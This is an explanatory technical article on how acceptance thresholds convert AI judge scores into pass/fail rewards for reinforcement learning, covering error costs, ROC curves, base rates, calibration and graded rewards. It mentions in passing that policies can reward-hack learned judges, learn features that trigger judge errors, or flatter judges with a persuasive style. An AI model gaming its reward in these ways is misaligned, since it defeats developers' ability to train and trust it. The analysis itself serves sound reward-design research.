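# Acceptance thresholds and error costs for AI judges used as pass/fail rewards

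## From a judge's score to a pass/fail reward

An AI judge is a model that scores another model's output or marks it as pass or fail. Developers of language models use such judges in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model produces outputs, receives a number (the reward) for each one, and changes so that well-rewarded outputs become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and a judge that checks whether outputs are correct is also called a verifier. Many systems use an acceptance threshold to convert the judge's score into a pass/fail reward. An output that scores at or above the threshold passes and receives a reward of 1, and any other output fails and receives 0.

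A judge can pass incorrect outputs or fail correct ones, and the threshold determines the balance between these errors. If the threshold is low, more incorrect outputs pass, and training reinforces them as if they were correct. Raising it causes more correct outputs to fail, and training then makes the policy less likely to produce them.

### The training loop

The most common recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of it into sampling, scoring, normalising and updating. With a threshold added, the round goes like this:

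1. The policy samples a group of outputs to the same prompt. DeepSeek drew 16 per question.
2. The judge scores each output.
3. The threshold turns each score into 1 or 0.
4. The training code compares each reward with the others in its group and gives every output an advantage, positive if it did better than the group's average and negative if it did worse.
5. The update changes the policy's parameters so that outputs with a positive advantage become likelier and outputs with a negative one less likely.

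*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) gives an example of steps 2 and 3. Yue and Vance trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions or abstain, with eight sampled answers per question. Their judges saw the question and a proposed answer and had to reply Yes or No. The score was the probability of "Yes" as the first word of the reply, divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Answers above the threshold earned 1, rejected answers earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. One judge gave the answer "Rome", for the capital of the Roman Republic, a score of 0.96. This score easily passes the usual threshold of 0.5 but fails the strictest one that Yue and Vance set for this judge, which is a little above 0.98. The policy then receives 0, the same reward as for a wild guess.

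Step 4 has a simple formula. Write $r_i$ for the reward of output $i$, $\bar r$ for the mean reward in its group and $\sigma$ for the group's standard deviation. The group-normalised advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

In a group of eight outputs where two pass, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation of a set of ones and zeros is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the share of ones, so here it is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each fail gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages of the two passes and six fails sum to zero.

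The size of the reinforcement depends on how rare a pass is. If only one of the eight answers had passed, it would have received an advantage of +2.65 and the seven fails −0.38 each. With four passes, each pass receives +1 and each fail −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method. When nearly all answers to a question pass or nearly all fail, the standard deviation is small and the advantages grow.

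If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tracks the share of such groups to measure how much signal a judge supplies. For the same reason, OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide warns that the method won't help a model whose scores are all at the minimum or all at the maximum.

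The formula doesn't include correctness. If one of the two passes in the group of eight is wrong, it still gets +1.73, the same as the correct one. The margin by which a response passes has no effect either. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) proves that advantages within a group always follow the same order as the rewards, so once the threshold has reduced the scores to ones and zeros, all passes get the same advantage, as do all fails.

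### Why use a judge, and why cut its scores

Developers tend to prefer an exact check where one exists. DeepSeek rewarded maths answers by comparing them with a known result, and code by running it against test cases. It didn't use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing the task. *DeepSeek-R1* did use reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which no rule can check. NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge* tutorial, part of the documentation for its training software, makes a similar division. It recommends deterministic checks for multiple choice, exact matches and runnable tests, and a judge for rubrics, nuanced questions of safety or style, and answers that may mean the same thing in different words.

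Even when an exam question has a known answer, an exact rule often cannot check it. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that only 60.3% of the maths problems they examined, and 45.4% of questions across many subjects, had a single numerical answer that a rule can verify. The reference answers in their maths test sets averaged between 34 and 54 words. When they trained a policy on this material with one standard algorithm, it scored 58.5% on maths with a rule-based pass/fail reward and 63.0% with a judge that compared each output with the reference answer. The gap may slightly overstate the judge's advantage, because the model that marked the final test had also supplied the verdicts in the judge's training data.

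Rule-based checkers also make mistakes on short answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, cites an audit of four configurations of widely used maths checkers. Depending on the configuration, the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer.

A judge can return a finely graded score, but many systems keep only a pass or a fail, partly for convenience. In the NVIDIA tutorial, which trains a model not to refuse harmless requests, the judge must end its reply with one of two labels. A few lines of code convert the label to a reward of 1.0 or 0.0, or give 0.5 if they find neither label. Rubric judges often work the same way. In the set-up that *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes, the judge answers True or False on each criterion, and every True adds a fixed weight to the score.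 When the judge does give a number, the cutoff becomes an explicit setting. One grader that OpenAI offers developers returns a score within a chosen range, and its configuration includes a field for a pass threshold.

Many systems also binarise their rewards to reduce hacking of the verifier, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presumably because flattering the judge can't raise the reward of an output that already passes. Scores are also hard to compare across judges, because different judges spread them over different ranges and a 0.8 from one may not mean the same as a 0.8 from another. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) found that simple pass/fail cuts did about as well as raw scores, and held up better when labelled examples were scarce, but it tested them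 for combining several verifiers, not for rewarding a policy.

Cole (2026) points out in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* that a pass/fail reward records whether a response passed but not how well it met the criterion, and recommends keeping at least three grades.

### Four outcomes, two operating points

A pass/fail judge can make two kinds of error. It can pass an incorrect output, which is a false acceptance (or false positive), or fail a correct one, which is a false rejection (or false negative).

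Several rates summarise how a judge performs:

- *Recall* is the share of correct outputs that pass, also called the true acceptance rate.
- The *false acceptance rate* is the share of incorrect outputs that pass.
- *Precision* is the share of passed outputs that are correct.
- The *base rate* is the share of the policy's outputs that are correct, whether for one prompt or over a whole batch.
- *Youden's index*, J, is recall minus the false acceptance rate. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that passes correct and incorrect outputs equally often has a J of 0, and a negative J means that it favours the incorrect ones.

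Recall and the false acceptance rate together make up the judge's operating point. Imagine one judge with two possible thresholds. At the lenient threshold it accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect ones; at the strict threshold it accepts 70% and 2%. Give it 1,000 outputs, half of them correct:

| | Lenient (90% / 20%) | Strict (70% / 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and passes | 450 | 350 |
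| Correct but fails (false rejection) | 50 | 150 |
| Incorrect but passes (false acceptance) | 100 | 10 |
| Incorrect and fails | 400 | 490 |
| All passes | 550 | 360 |
| Precision | 450/550 = 81.8% | 350/360 = 97.2% |
| Youden's index J | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The lenient judge makes 150 mistakes and the strict one 160, and their J differs by only 0.02. Any measure that counts the two kinds of error alike would rate them almost equally, but they would send quite different rewards to a policy. Nearly one in five of the lenient judge's passes reinforces something wrong, compared with one in 36 of the strict judge's. However, the strict judge marks 100 more correct outputs as failures. Which judge is better depends on the cost ratio, meaning how many false rejections are as bad as one false acceptance. It also depends on the base rate, which the table fixes at 50%, because precision changes with the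 base rate even when the operating point stays the same.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false acceptance rate on the horizontal axis at every threshold. As the threshold drops from the top of the scale to the bottom, the operating point moves from the lower left corner, where nothing passes, to the upper right, where everything does. A judge that guesses at random stays on the diagonal between these corners. Rad and colleagues note that J is the height of an operating point above that diagonal.

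Changing a judge's threshold only moves it to another point on the same curve, so reaching a higher curve takes a better judge. *SeekJudge* (2026), a study of judges for agents that operate computers, plots its own scoring model as a curve and rival judges that answer only yes or no as single points. On one benchmark, the model's curve passes above a rival's point, with 70% recall compared with the rival's 54% at the same false acceptance rate.

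The two imaginary operating points are close to those of real judges. In the trivia experiment by Yue and Vance, a judge built on the open model OLMo-2 accepted 89% of one policy's correct answers and 18% of its incorrect ones at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of about 0.70 it accepted 73% and 7%, and at 0.84 it accepted 52% and 2%. A Gemma-4 judge with a threshold of 0.963 accepted 74% of correct answers and 4% of incorrect ones. At strict thresholds, the imaginary judge separates correct from incorrect answers somewhat better than these two. Instructing a judge to be strict had far less effect than raising the threshold. When Yue and Vance told another judge to say Yes only if it was certain, the share of correct answers it rejected rose only from 8.9% to 10.4%.

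Other judges strike a very different balance between the two kinds of error, one that nobody chose deliberately. Gupta and Joshi report one language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of incorrect maths answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A specialised reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Their J values are about 0.50 and 0.59, but the test sets differed, so these figures do not rank the two.

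None of these rates shows which outputs a judge gets wrong. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random when its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, so the error rates stay constant however the policy changes. If an error depends on a feature of the output, such as a keyword or a format, the policy can learn to trigger or avoid it, and the rates then shift during training.

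A developer with such a judge has to decide where on its curve to set the threshold, or whether to use one at all. The answer also depends on how training changes the conditions, as the base rate rises and the policy's outputs drift away from those used to measure the judge. If false acceptances turn out to be the more harmful error, the developer also has to decide whether to account for that, either by penalising them more heavily when training the judge or by giving passes and fails different weights in the policy's update.

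## Where to set the cut, and whether to cut at all

Suppose that a judge's scores are calibrated: of all the outputs that score 0.7, 70% are correct, and likewise for every other score. The best threshold then depends only on what the two kinds of error cost. Write $p$ for an output's score, $c_{FA}$ for the cost of a false acceptance and $c_{FR}$ for the cost of a false rejection. Passing the output has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FA}$, because the output is incorrect with probability $1-p$. Failing it has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FR}$. Passing costs no more than failing when

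$$p \ge \frac{c_{FA}}{c_{FA}+c_{FR}}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two error costs. If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A cost ratio of 4 gives 4/5 = 0.8, and a ratio of 9 gives 0.9. The classical source for this rule is Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which also allows correct decisions to have costs or benefits. The version here sets those to zero.

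The imaginary judge's two operating points illustrate the rule. With 1,000 outputs, half of them correct, lowering the threshold from strict to lenient admits another 190 outputs, of which 100 are correct and 90 incorrect. Only about 53% of this extra group is correct, but the lenient judge's overall precision is 82% because most of the outputs it passes would also pass the strict threshold. Admitting the group avoids 100 false rejections and adds 90 false acceptances, so it is worthwhile only if a false acceptance costs less than 100/90 ≈ 1.11 times as much as a false rejection. At a cost ratio of 4, the lenient threshold costs 4 × 100 + 50 = 450 units and the strict one 4 × 10 + 150 = 190.

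The cost ratio is hard to estimate. A bank can estimate how much it loses by making a bad loan or turning away a good customer. In reinforcement learning, the cost of a wrong verdict is its effect on the policy many updates later, which a developer can't determine from the verdict itself.

### Scores that are not probabilities

If the judge's scores aren't calibrated, a threshold of 0.8 enforces a cost ratio other than the 4 the developer wanted. For example, if only 60% of the outputs that an overconfident judge scores at 0.8 are correct, the threshold implies a ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

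The strictness of a threshold also depends on the judge. In Yue and Vance's trivia experiment, 0.8 would have been strict for the OLMo-2 judge and lenient for the Gemma-4 judge.

Labelled outputs can be used to check a judge's calibration, and two operating points are enough for a rough test. When the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.70, the OLMo-2 judge's recall fell by 16 points and its false acceptance rate by 11. If half of all answers are correct, then 16/27 ≈ 59% of the answers scoring in that band are correct. Between 0.70 and 0.84, recall fell by 21 points and false acceptance by 5, so 81% of the answers in that band are correct. The scores are therefore fairly well calibrated at that base rate. At a base rate of 20%, the same bands would be 27% and 51% correct, so a threshold that suits one stage of training may not suit another.

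Many reward models pose a more basic problem because the absolute level of their scores means nothing. They learn from pairs of outputs, and their training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* describes Weaver, a system for combining verifiers that rescales each verifier's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. A score of 0.5 then marks the middle of the observed range, which a single extreme output can shift.

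A judge that ranks outputs well but gives miscalibrated scores is easy to correct. The developer can fit a curve from scores to the observed share of correct outputs, or just pick the threshold with the lowest total error cost on a labelled sample. Neither fix works if the same score implies different chances of being correct on different kinds of prompt. Weaver's developers tested this by using the true labels to sort questions by difficulty, then searching for the best threshold between 0.05 and 0.95 in each group. The share of questions on which Weaver picked a correct answer rose from 70.0% to 74.8% for answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, but only from 87.7% to 88.7% for a 70-billion-parameter model. They concluded that, at the larger size, one well-chosen threshold for all questions captures most of the benefit of the verifiers. In a related test on the larger model, splitting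 the questions into five groups lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 79.3%.

### Rules that do not ask for a cost ratio

Developers who can't name a cost ratio often choose the threshold by another criterion. If the score is calibrated, they can work out the assumptions about error costs behind several of these criteria.

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equals twice the number of correct passes divided by the number of passes plus the number of correct outputs. Passing one more output, with probability $p$ of being correct, adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if $2p$ is greater than the current F1. The threshold on $p$ that maximizes F1 is therefore half the maximum F1, so it is never above 0.5. Choosing a threshold by F1 means treating a false acceptance as no worse than a false rejection, and usually as less bad.

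Maximizing Youden's index J, which is also the gap between the average rewards of correct and incorrect outputs, gives a different threshold, the base rate $\pi$. Passing another output with probability $p$ of being correct raises recall in proportion to $p/\pi$ and the false acceptance rate in proportion to $(1-p)/(1-\pi)$, so it raises J when $p > \pi$. If a policy is right 20% of the time, this threshold passes any output with more than a 20% chance of being correct.

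The table applies these rules and some others to the imaginary judge, with half of the outputs correct.

| Rule | Threshold on a calibrated score | Lenient or strict? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 0.5 | 0.5 | Lenient (150 errors against 160) |
| Best F1 | Half the best F1 | Lenient (0.857 against 0.814) |
| Highest J | The base rate | Lenient (0.70 against 0.68) |
| Precision of at least 95% | The lowest that meets the floor | Strict (97.2% against 81.8%) |
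| Pass the top 15% | Wherever the top 15% begins | Stricter than both, which pass 55% and 36% |
| Pass rate equal to base rate | Wherever half of the outputs pass | Between the two |
| Cost ratio of 4 | 0.8 | Strict (190 units against 450) |

A fixed cut of 0.5, F1 and J all favour the lenient point by small margins. A developer who believes false acceptances do more harm than false rejections has reason to be wary of all three.

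A precision floor is stricter, but it applies to the average across all passed outputs, not to those just above the threshold. A floor of 80% would allow the lenient threshold, even though only slightly more than half of the 190 extra outputs it passes are acceptable. A quantile rule needs no labels, but it passes the same share of outputs whether the batch is good or bad. Matching the pass rate to the base rate produces equal numbers of false acceptances and false rejections, even when one kind of error is more harmful than the other.

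Comparing the pass rate with the base rate, the share of outputs that are correct, is still a useful check on a threshold. If half of the outputs are correct and 99% pass, the verdicts carry almost no information. When the base rate is between 20% and 80%, Weaver discards any verifier whose pass rate falls outside that range. Dropping verifiers with extreme pass rates raised Weaver's average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%.

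### Tests of the rules, and thresholds in use

The Weaver paper also compared several of these rules: leaving the scores as they were, cutting them at 0.5, matching each verifier's pass rate to the share of correct answers, and passing only the top 15%. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) was then trained on the results to choose one answer from many, using 1% to 20% of the questions as labelled data. The four treatments differed only modestly in how often the chosen answer was correct. The 15% rule did particularly well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the scores were heavily skewed.

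In a test of the full system with a fixed threshold of 0.5, Weaver chose a correct answer 79.0% of the time, averaged over four benchmarks. Using 1% of the data as labelled examples raised this to about 84%, and using 5% raised it to about 87%, after which more labels made no difference. Most of the improvement came from GPQA, where accuracy rose from 52.0% to 72.7%. On college-level questions from the MMLU benchmark, it rose by only about one point. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* describes the baseline as a 0.5 threshold in its results table but as a split at the median score in its text, so the result is better evidence for using a few labels than against a 0.5 threshold.

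Developers rarely explain why they chose a particular threshold. Weaver's developers call 0.5 the default for reward models. They passed only the top 15% in order to keep confident predictions, but that reason would justify 10% or 25% equally well. OpenAI lets developers who use its grader choose the threshold, and NVIDIA's judge outputs one of two labels, so it has no threshold to set.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the threshold in *SkillFusion*, which triggers a second opinion rather than deciding pass or fail. Their system merges instruction files written for AI agents, and a judge labels pairs of instructions as conflicting or compatible. If the judge's confidence is below 0.65, a second judge re-examines the pair. Moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 raised the share of pairs re-examined from 20% to 61%. Precision rose from 83% to 86%, recall stayed near 82%, and success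 on the agents' tasks changed by less than one percentage point. A poorly chosen threshold does little harm when it only triggers a second opinion, and the main drawback is the extra calls to the judge. A developer could also send borderline outputs in training to a second judge.

None of these threshold comparisons involved training a policy. Weaver picks an answer from a pool, and SkillFusion filters a judge's verdicts. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) also compares scoring methods by the answer each one selects from a set of samples, although one of the models that supplied the samples was trained on a reward from the paper's own checker. Selection depends only on which output ranks first, but a training update uses every verdict in the group, so a rule that reliably finds the best answer may still reward several wrong ones.

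### Judges that give only a verdict

Many judges produce no score, so the choice of model fixes the operating point. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained specifically for checking answers with general-purpose language models, using nearly 4,000 expert-level questions in maths, physics, chemistry and biology. Each verifier was given a question, a reference answer and a response from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and judged whether the response agreed with the reference. Human annotators had marked 45% of the responses as correct.

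Li and colleagues report accuracy and recall, which we can use to estimate the false acceptance rate if we assume the same 45% base rate. The figures below are for verifiers that saw the full response and could write up to about 4,000 tokens before deciding.

| Verifier | Type | Accuracy | Recall | Estimated false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B-I | specialised | 90.1% | 85.5% | 6% |
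| general-verify | specialised | 79.0% | 93.0% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | general | 91.1% | 93.7% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | general | 81.9% | 93.5% | 28% |

Replacing the DeepSeek model with xVerify would be much like moving from a lenient threshold to a strict one. Li and colleagues conclude that specialised verifiers tend to be strict and general models inclusive, but the table has exceptions in both groups. The specialised verifier general-verify accepts the most incorrect answers of the four, and Qwen3-14B, a general model, has the best accuracy and recall without any special training.

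A verifier's operating point may differ between subjects. xVerify-8B-I, for example, had a recall of 96.5% in chemistry but only 55.8% in maths. If it were used to train a policy on both subjects, it would wrongly reject almost half of the policy's correct maths answers but very few of its correct chemistry answers.

A developer can adjust how strict a verdict-only judge is. If the developer can see the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No", they can be used as a score, as in the experiment by Yue and Vance. Otherwise the developer can ask the judge several times and require, say, four acceptances out of five. This helps less than it would if the answers were independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), an analysis of sampling with imperfect verifiers, stresses that repeated calls on the same output are not independent.

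Li and colleagues recommend using a general model as a coarse filter and a specialised one for the final decision. If the DeepSeek model and xVerify made independent errors, the pair would accept about 80% of correct answers and 2% of incorrect ones. In practice the two models probably misjudge many of the same answers, so the false acceptance rate would be higher than 2%.

### Strong selection and the bottom of the curve

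A strict threshold uses only a small part of the judge's ROC curve, near the lower left corner, where almost no incorrect outputs pass. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how much the results depend on that part for two ways of using a judge to choose among a model's answers. In rejection sampling, the model generates answers until one reaches the threshold. In best-of-N, the model generates N answers and the one the judge scores highest is chosen.

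The accuracy of rejection sampling is the judge's precision, and the average number of answers needed to find one that passes is 1 divided by the pass rate. With a base rate of 50%, the lenient judge passes one in every 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8 answers on average, and 82% of the answers it passes are correct. The strict judge passes one in every 1/0.36 ≈ 2.8, and 97% of those are correct.

Raising the threshold further moves the operating point down towards the origin. Let $s$ be the slope of the curve there, meaning how many points of recall each point of false acceptance buys. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as the selection becomes ever stricter, accuracy approaches

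$$\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-\pi)}$$

Best-of-N approaches the same limit as N grows. Suppose the imaginary judge's curve runs in a straight line from the origin to the strict point. Its slope is then 0.70/0.02 = 35, and with a base rate of 50% the limit is 35/36 ≈ 97.2%. The strict threshold already achieves this, so raising it would reject more correct outputs without improving accuracy. With a slope of 100 at the origin, the limit would be 99%. Accuracy reaches 100% only if some correct outputs score higher than every incorrect one.

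A judge's performance under weak selection reveals little about this limit. The accuracy of best-of-2 depends only on the base rate and the area under the whole ROC curve (the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one). Two judges with the same area can have very different slopes at the origin. Dorner and colleagues prove that, whatever accuracy one observes up to a given amount of sampling, the eventual accuracy could be anything from 0 to perfect. Even if the curve has the usual concave shape, where each loosening of the threshold adds less recall than the one before, one can't tell from these observations whether accuracy has stopped improving or will become perfect with more sampling.

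The same thing happened in experiments with Qwen3 and Llama models. On one question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, several judges gave almost identical results with up to three samples and diverged with more. Over the whole test set, a judge with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as one with 32 billion with few samples, but worse with many.

A bound in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* helps explain why a judge can look good at first. With N samples, a judge's false acceptances can lower the success rate by at most N times its false acceptance rate, compared with a judge that has the same recall but never accepts an incorrect answer. For five samples, that limit is 10 percentage points for the strict judge. For the lenient judge it is 100 points, which guarantees nothing because no larger drop is possible.

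Small scoring errors near the top of the scale also matter under strong selection. Vaidya and colleagues built a symbolic checker that scores answers to causal-reasoning questions from 0 to 6, then trained a small language model to imitate it. The model's typical error was 0.83 points. When each method chose one answer from eight, the checker was right 79.9% of the time and the model 77.1%, no better than taking the most common answer (77.0%). Vaidya and colleagues attribute this to errors large enough to swap neighbouring scores at the top, which are the only scores that affect the choice.

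Some judges can't be made strict by raising the threshold, because too many outputs share the highest score. Vaidya and colleagues asked a 12-billion-parameter language model to rate the validity of answers to a hard set of causal questions. It gave 78% of them its top score, so no threshold can separate those answers. Only about 7% of the first answers sampled were correct, so even if the top group contained every correct answer, its precision would be around 9%. Dorner and colleagues had judges rate each answer from 0 to 10 five times and averaged the ratings. Even at the maximum threshold, rejection sampling often accepted an answer within a few samples.

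The bottom of the curve is also the hardest to measure. If a developer tests the strict judge on 100 incorrect outputs and 2 of them pass, the 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. With a recall of 70% and a base rate of 50%, precision could be anywhere from 91% to well over 99%. With 1,000 incorrect outputs and 20 passes, the interval narrows to about 1.2% to 3.1%.

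Dorner and colleagues also connect their result to reinforcement learning, where training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. They prove that, as this penalty shrinks towards zero, the best policy under a pass/fail reward becomes the original model restricted to outputs that pass. That policy's accuracy on a prompt equals the judge's precision on the original model's outputs, so at a base rate of 50% the lenient threshold would lead to 82% accuracy and the strict one to 97%.

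This result describes an ideal optimum for a single prompt, and the paper's experiments did not train a policy. With no penalty, a policy that produced only false acceptances would also get full reward, and a real training run can end up producing any mix of passing outputs. The theorem still shows that a judge's errors at a strict threshold can limit a policy even when the training algorithm works perfectly.

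### Keeping more than pass and fail

A developer could also reward the policy with several grades or a continuous score instead of using a single threshold. Cole argues for at least three grades, because one cut hides a whole class of changes in the policy's outputs. Suppose a judge scores each criterion internally and passes anything above 0.6, and two outputs score 0.5 and 0.7. If every score moves 50% further from the cut, these become 0.45 and 0.75. Neither verdict changes, although the near miss has become a clearer failure. A "partly met" grade starting at 0.48 would reveal the change, because the first output would drop from partly met to not met.

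Cole proves that, if the scores follow a normal distribution, even the full pattern of pass/fail verdicts across all criteria can't reveal a stretch like this. Adding a second fixed threshold to each criterion, which creates three grades instead of two, is enough to reveal it. To test this, Cole trained a small Qwen model on maths and college-level science problems, with a larger Qwen model judging seven criteria, and artificially stretched the scores on each criterion in turn by a factor of 1.5. In all 14 cases the pass/fail verdicts stayed the same while the three-grade results changed. A statistical test that knew both distributions in advance would have detected the change from 1,024 outputs at least 96.5% of the time.

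These stretches were constructed, and four searches through real outputs found no natural example of a harmful change that was exactly invisible. Cole's statistical model fitted the maths and science data only approximately, and it failed on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Adding more grades also doesn't help if the policy learns a persuasive style that lifts every criterion in proportion to how strongly that criterion reflects general quality, because the result looks like real improvement on any scale, even a continuous one. In one constructed case, two policies had identical grades although their predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points, a difference that only a reference check from outside the judge can catch.

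Cole's experiment tests what a developer can detect from the grades, not whether three grades train a better policy than two. With group-normalised advantages, a middle grade can slightly reinforce outputs that only partly meet the criterion. Take a group of eight outputs in which two fully meet the criterion, two partly meet it and four fail. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the advantages are about +1.51, +0.30 and −0.90. Under a pass/fail reward, the two partial outputs would have counted as failures and received about −0.58 each.

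If one output in the group is partly right and the other seven fail, the partly right one gets +2.65. A lone fully correct output would get the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a reward of 0.5 and a reward of 1. The group therefore provides a training signal where pass/fail rewards would have provided none. Its usefulness depends on whether a partly right output is a step towards a correct answer or just a wrong answer that looks good.

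The most detailed evidence on continuous scores comes from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026). An ordinary judge reports its most likely score, whereas the paper's method averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each. If a judge gives a 60% probability to a 5 and 40% to a 4, it would normally report 5, but the average is 4.6. On pairs of attempts at command-line computing tasks, the ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score 26.7% of the time, while the averaged scores never tied. A finer scale also raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%.

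Breaking ties also produces mistakes. Kwok and colleagues had a judge compare one correct and one incorrect attempt at the same task 100 times. On a five-point scale, the ordinary judge ranked the correct attempt higher 12 times, tied the two 88 times and never ranked the correct one lower. The averaged score on the same scale was right 69 times and wrong 31 times. With a 20-point scale, it was right 77 times and wrong 23 times. A policy trained on the finer score would get more information, but it would also get some wrong rankings where the coarse score would have tied the attempts.

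A finer score doesn't help if the judge can't tell good outputs from bad. When Vaidya and colleagues replaced their 12-billion-parameter judge with one of 72 billion, the scores spread out much more widely, but the answers the larger judge selected were correct 8.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a majority vote.

Weaver also trained a logistic regression to combine the verifiers, and keeping the continuous scores beat converting them to pass or fail on all five benchmarks, by 2.9 to 6.4 percentage points. This seems to conflict with the modest differences in Weaver's other comparison. The amount of labelled data probably explains the discrepancy, because simple cuts have an advantage when labels are scarce.

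Kwok and colleagues used their score to train policies. On maths problems, they added it to the usual rewards for a correct answer and correct formatting, and an 8-billion-parameter model reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer steps. The gain was larger in a robotics task, where the policy needed a little over half as many steps and finished with a success rate of 76%, compared with 69%. In both cases the policy also received a reward that didn't come from the judge. The experiments therefore show that a graded score can usefully supplement a trusted check, particularly when every output in a group fails that check, but not how a graded reward compares with a thresholded one when the judge is the only source of reward.

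In that situation, a continuous reward brings back the incentive to flatter the judge, which a threshold removes. A developer can get some of the benefit of both by basing the reward only on pass or fail but logging the full scores, so the stretches Cole describes remain visible.

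## Precision and the share of correct outputs

A policy that gets 5% of its outputs right at the start of training may get 80% right by the end. Even if the judge and its threshold never change, an output that passes is far less likely to be correct at the start. Nearly all the early outputs are incorrect, so even if the judge rejects most of them, the ones that pass can outnumber the correct outputs that pass.

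As before, $\pi$ is the base rate. Write TPR for recall and FPR for the false acceptance rate. A share $\pi \times \text{TPR}$ of all outputs is correct and passes, and a share $(1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}$ is incorrect and passes. This gives the precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

The table applies this formula to 1,000 outputs from the imaginary judge.

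| Base rate | Lenient: correct and incorrect passes | Lenient precision | Strict: correct and incorrect passes | Strict precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 and 190 | 19% | 35 and 19 | 65% |
| 20% | 180 and 160 | 53% | 140 and 16 | 90% |
| 50% | 450 and 100 | 82% | 350 and 10 | 97% |
| 80% | 720 and 40 | 95% | 560 and 4 | 99% |

At a base rate of 5%, the lenient judge rewards more than four incorrect outputs for every correct one. Moving to the strict threshold avoids 171 false acceptances and adds 10 false rejections. At a base rate of 80%, the same move avoids 36 false acceptances and adds 160 false rejections. With a cost ratio of 4, the strict threshold is therefore better at 5%, and the lenient one is slightly better at 80% (a total cost of 240 units against 256).

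The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of correct outputs for each incorrect one:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

Acceptance by the judge multiplies the odds that an output is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 4.5 at the lenient threshold and 35 at the strict one. A precision of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which requires a ratio of 171 at a base rate of 5%, 9 at 50% and 2.25 at 80%. At 70% recall, a judge with a ratio of 171 accepts about four in every 1,000 incorrect outputs. The lenient judge reaches 90% precision at a base rate of 67%, and the strict one at about 20%.

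The same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) examines tools that flag made-up references in academic papers. If 2% of references are made up, only about 16% of the best independent tool's flags are correct. That corresponds to a ratio of about 9, so its precision would be about 90% if half of the references were made up. Varying the base rate from 1% to 5% barely changed the tools' ranking by precision, because the base rate multiplies every tool's odds by the same factor. A developer can therefore expect judges ranked by precision at one base rate to keep the same order at another if their error rates stay the same, although the precision figures will change.

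### Hard prompts in a mixed batch

The base rate also affects what a score means. Suppose that a judge's scores are calibrated on outputs of which half are correct, so a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If the base rate falls to 10%, the odds before judging fall from 1 to 1/9. The score now means odds of 4/9, or a probability of about 0.31. In general, a score $p$ calibrated at base rate $\pi$ corresponds to a new probability $p'$ at base rate $\pi'$:

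$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

This correction follows from Bayes' rule and assumes that the distribution of scores within each group, correct and incorrect outputs, stays the same. To keep enforcing a cost ratio of 4, the developer would have to raise the threshold on the original score from 0.8 to 0.97 if 10% of outputs are correct, and could lower it to 0.5 if 80% are correct.

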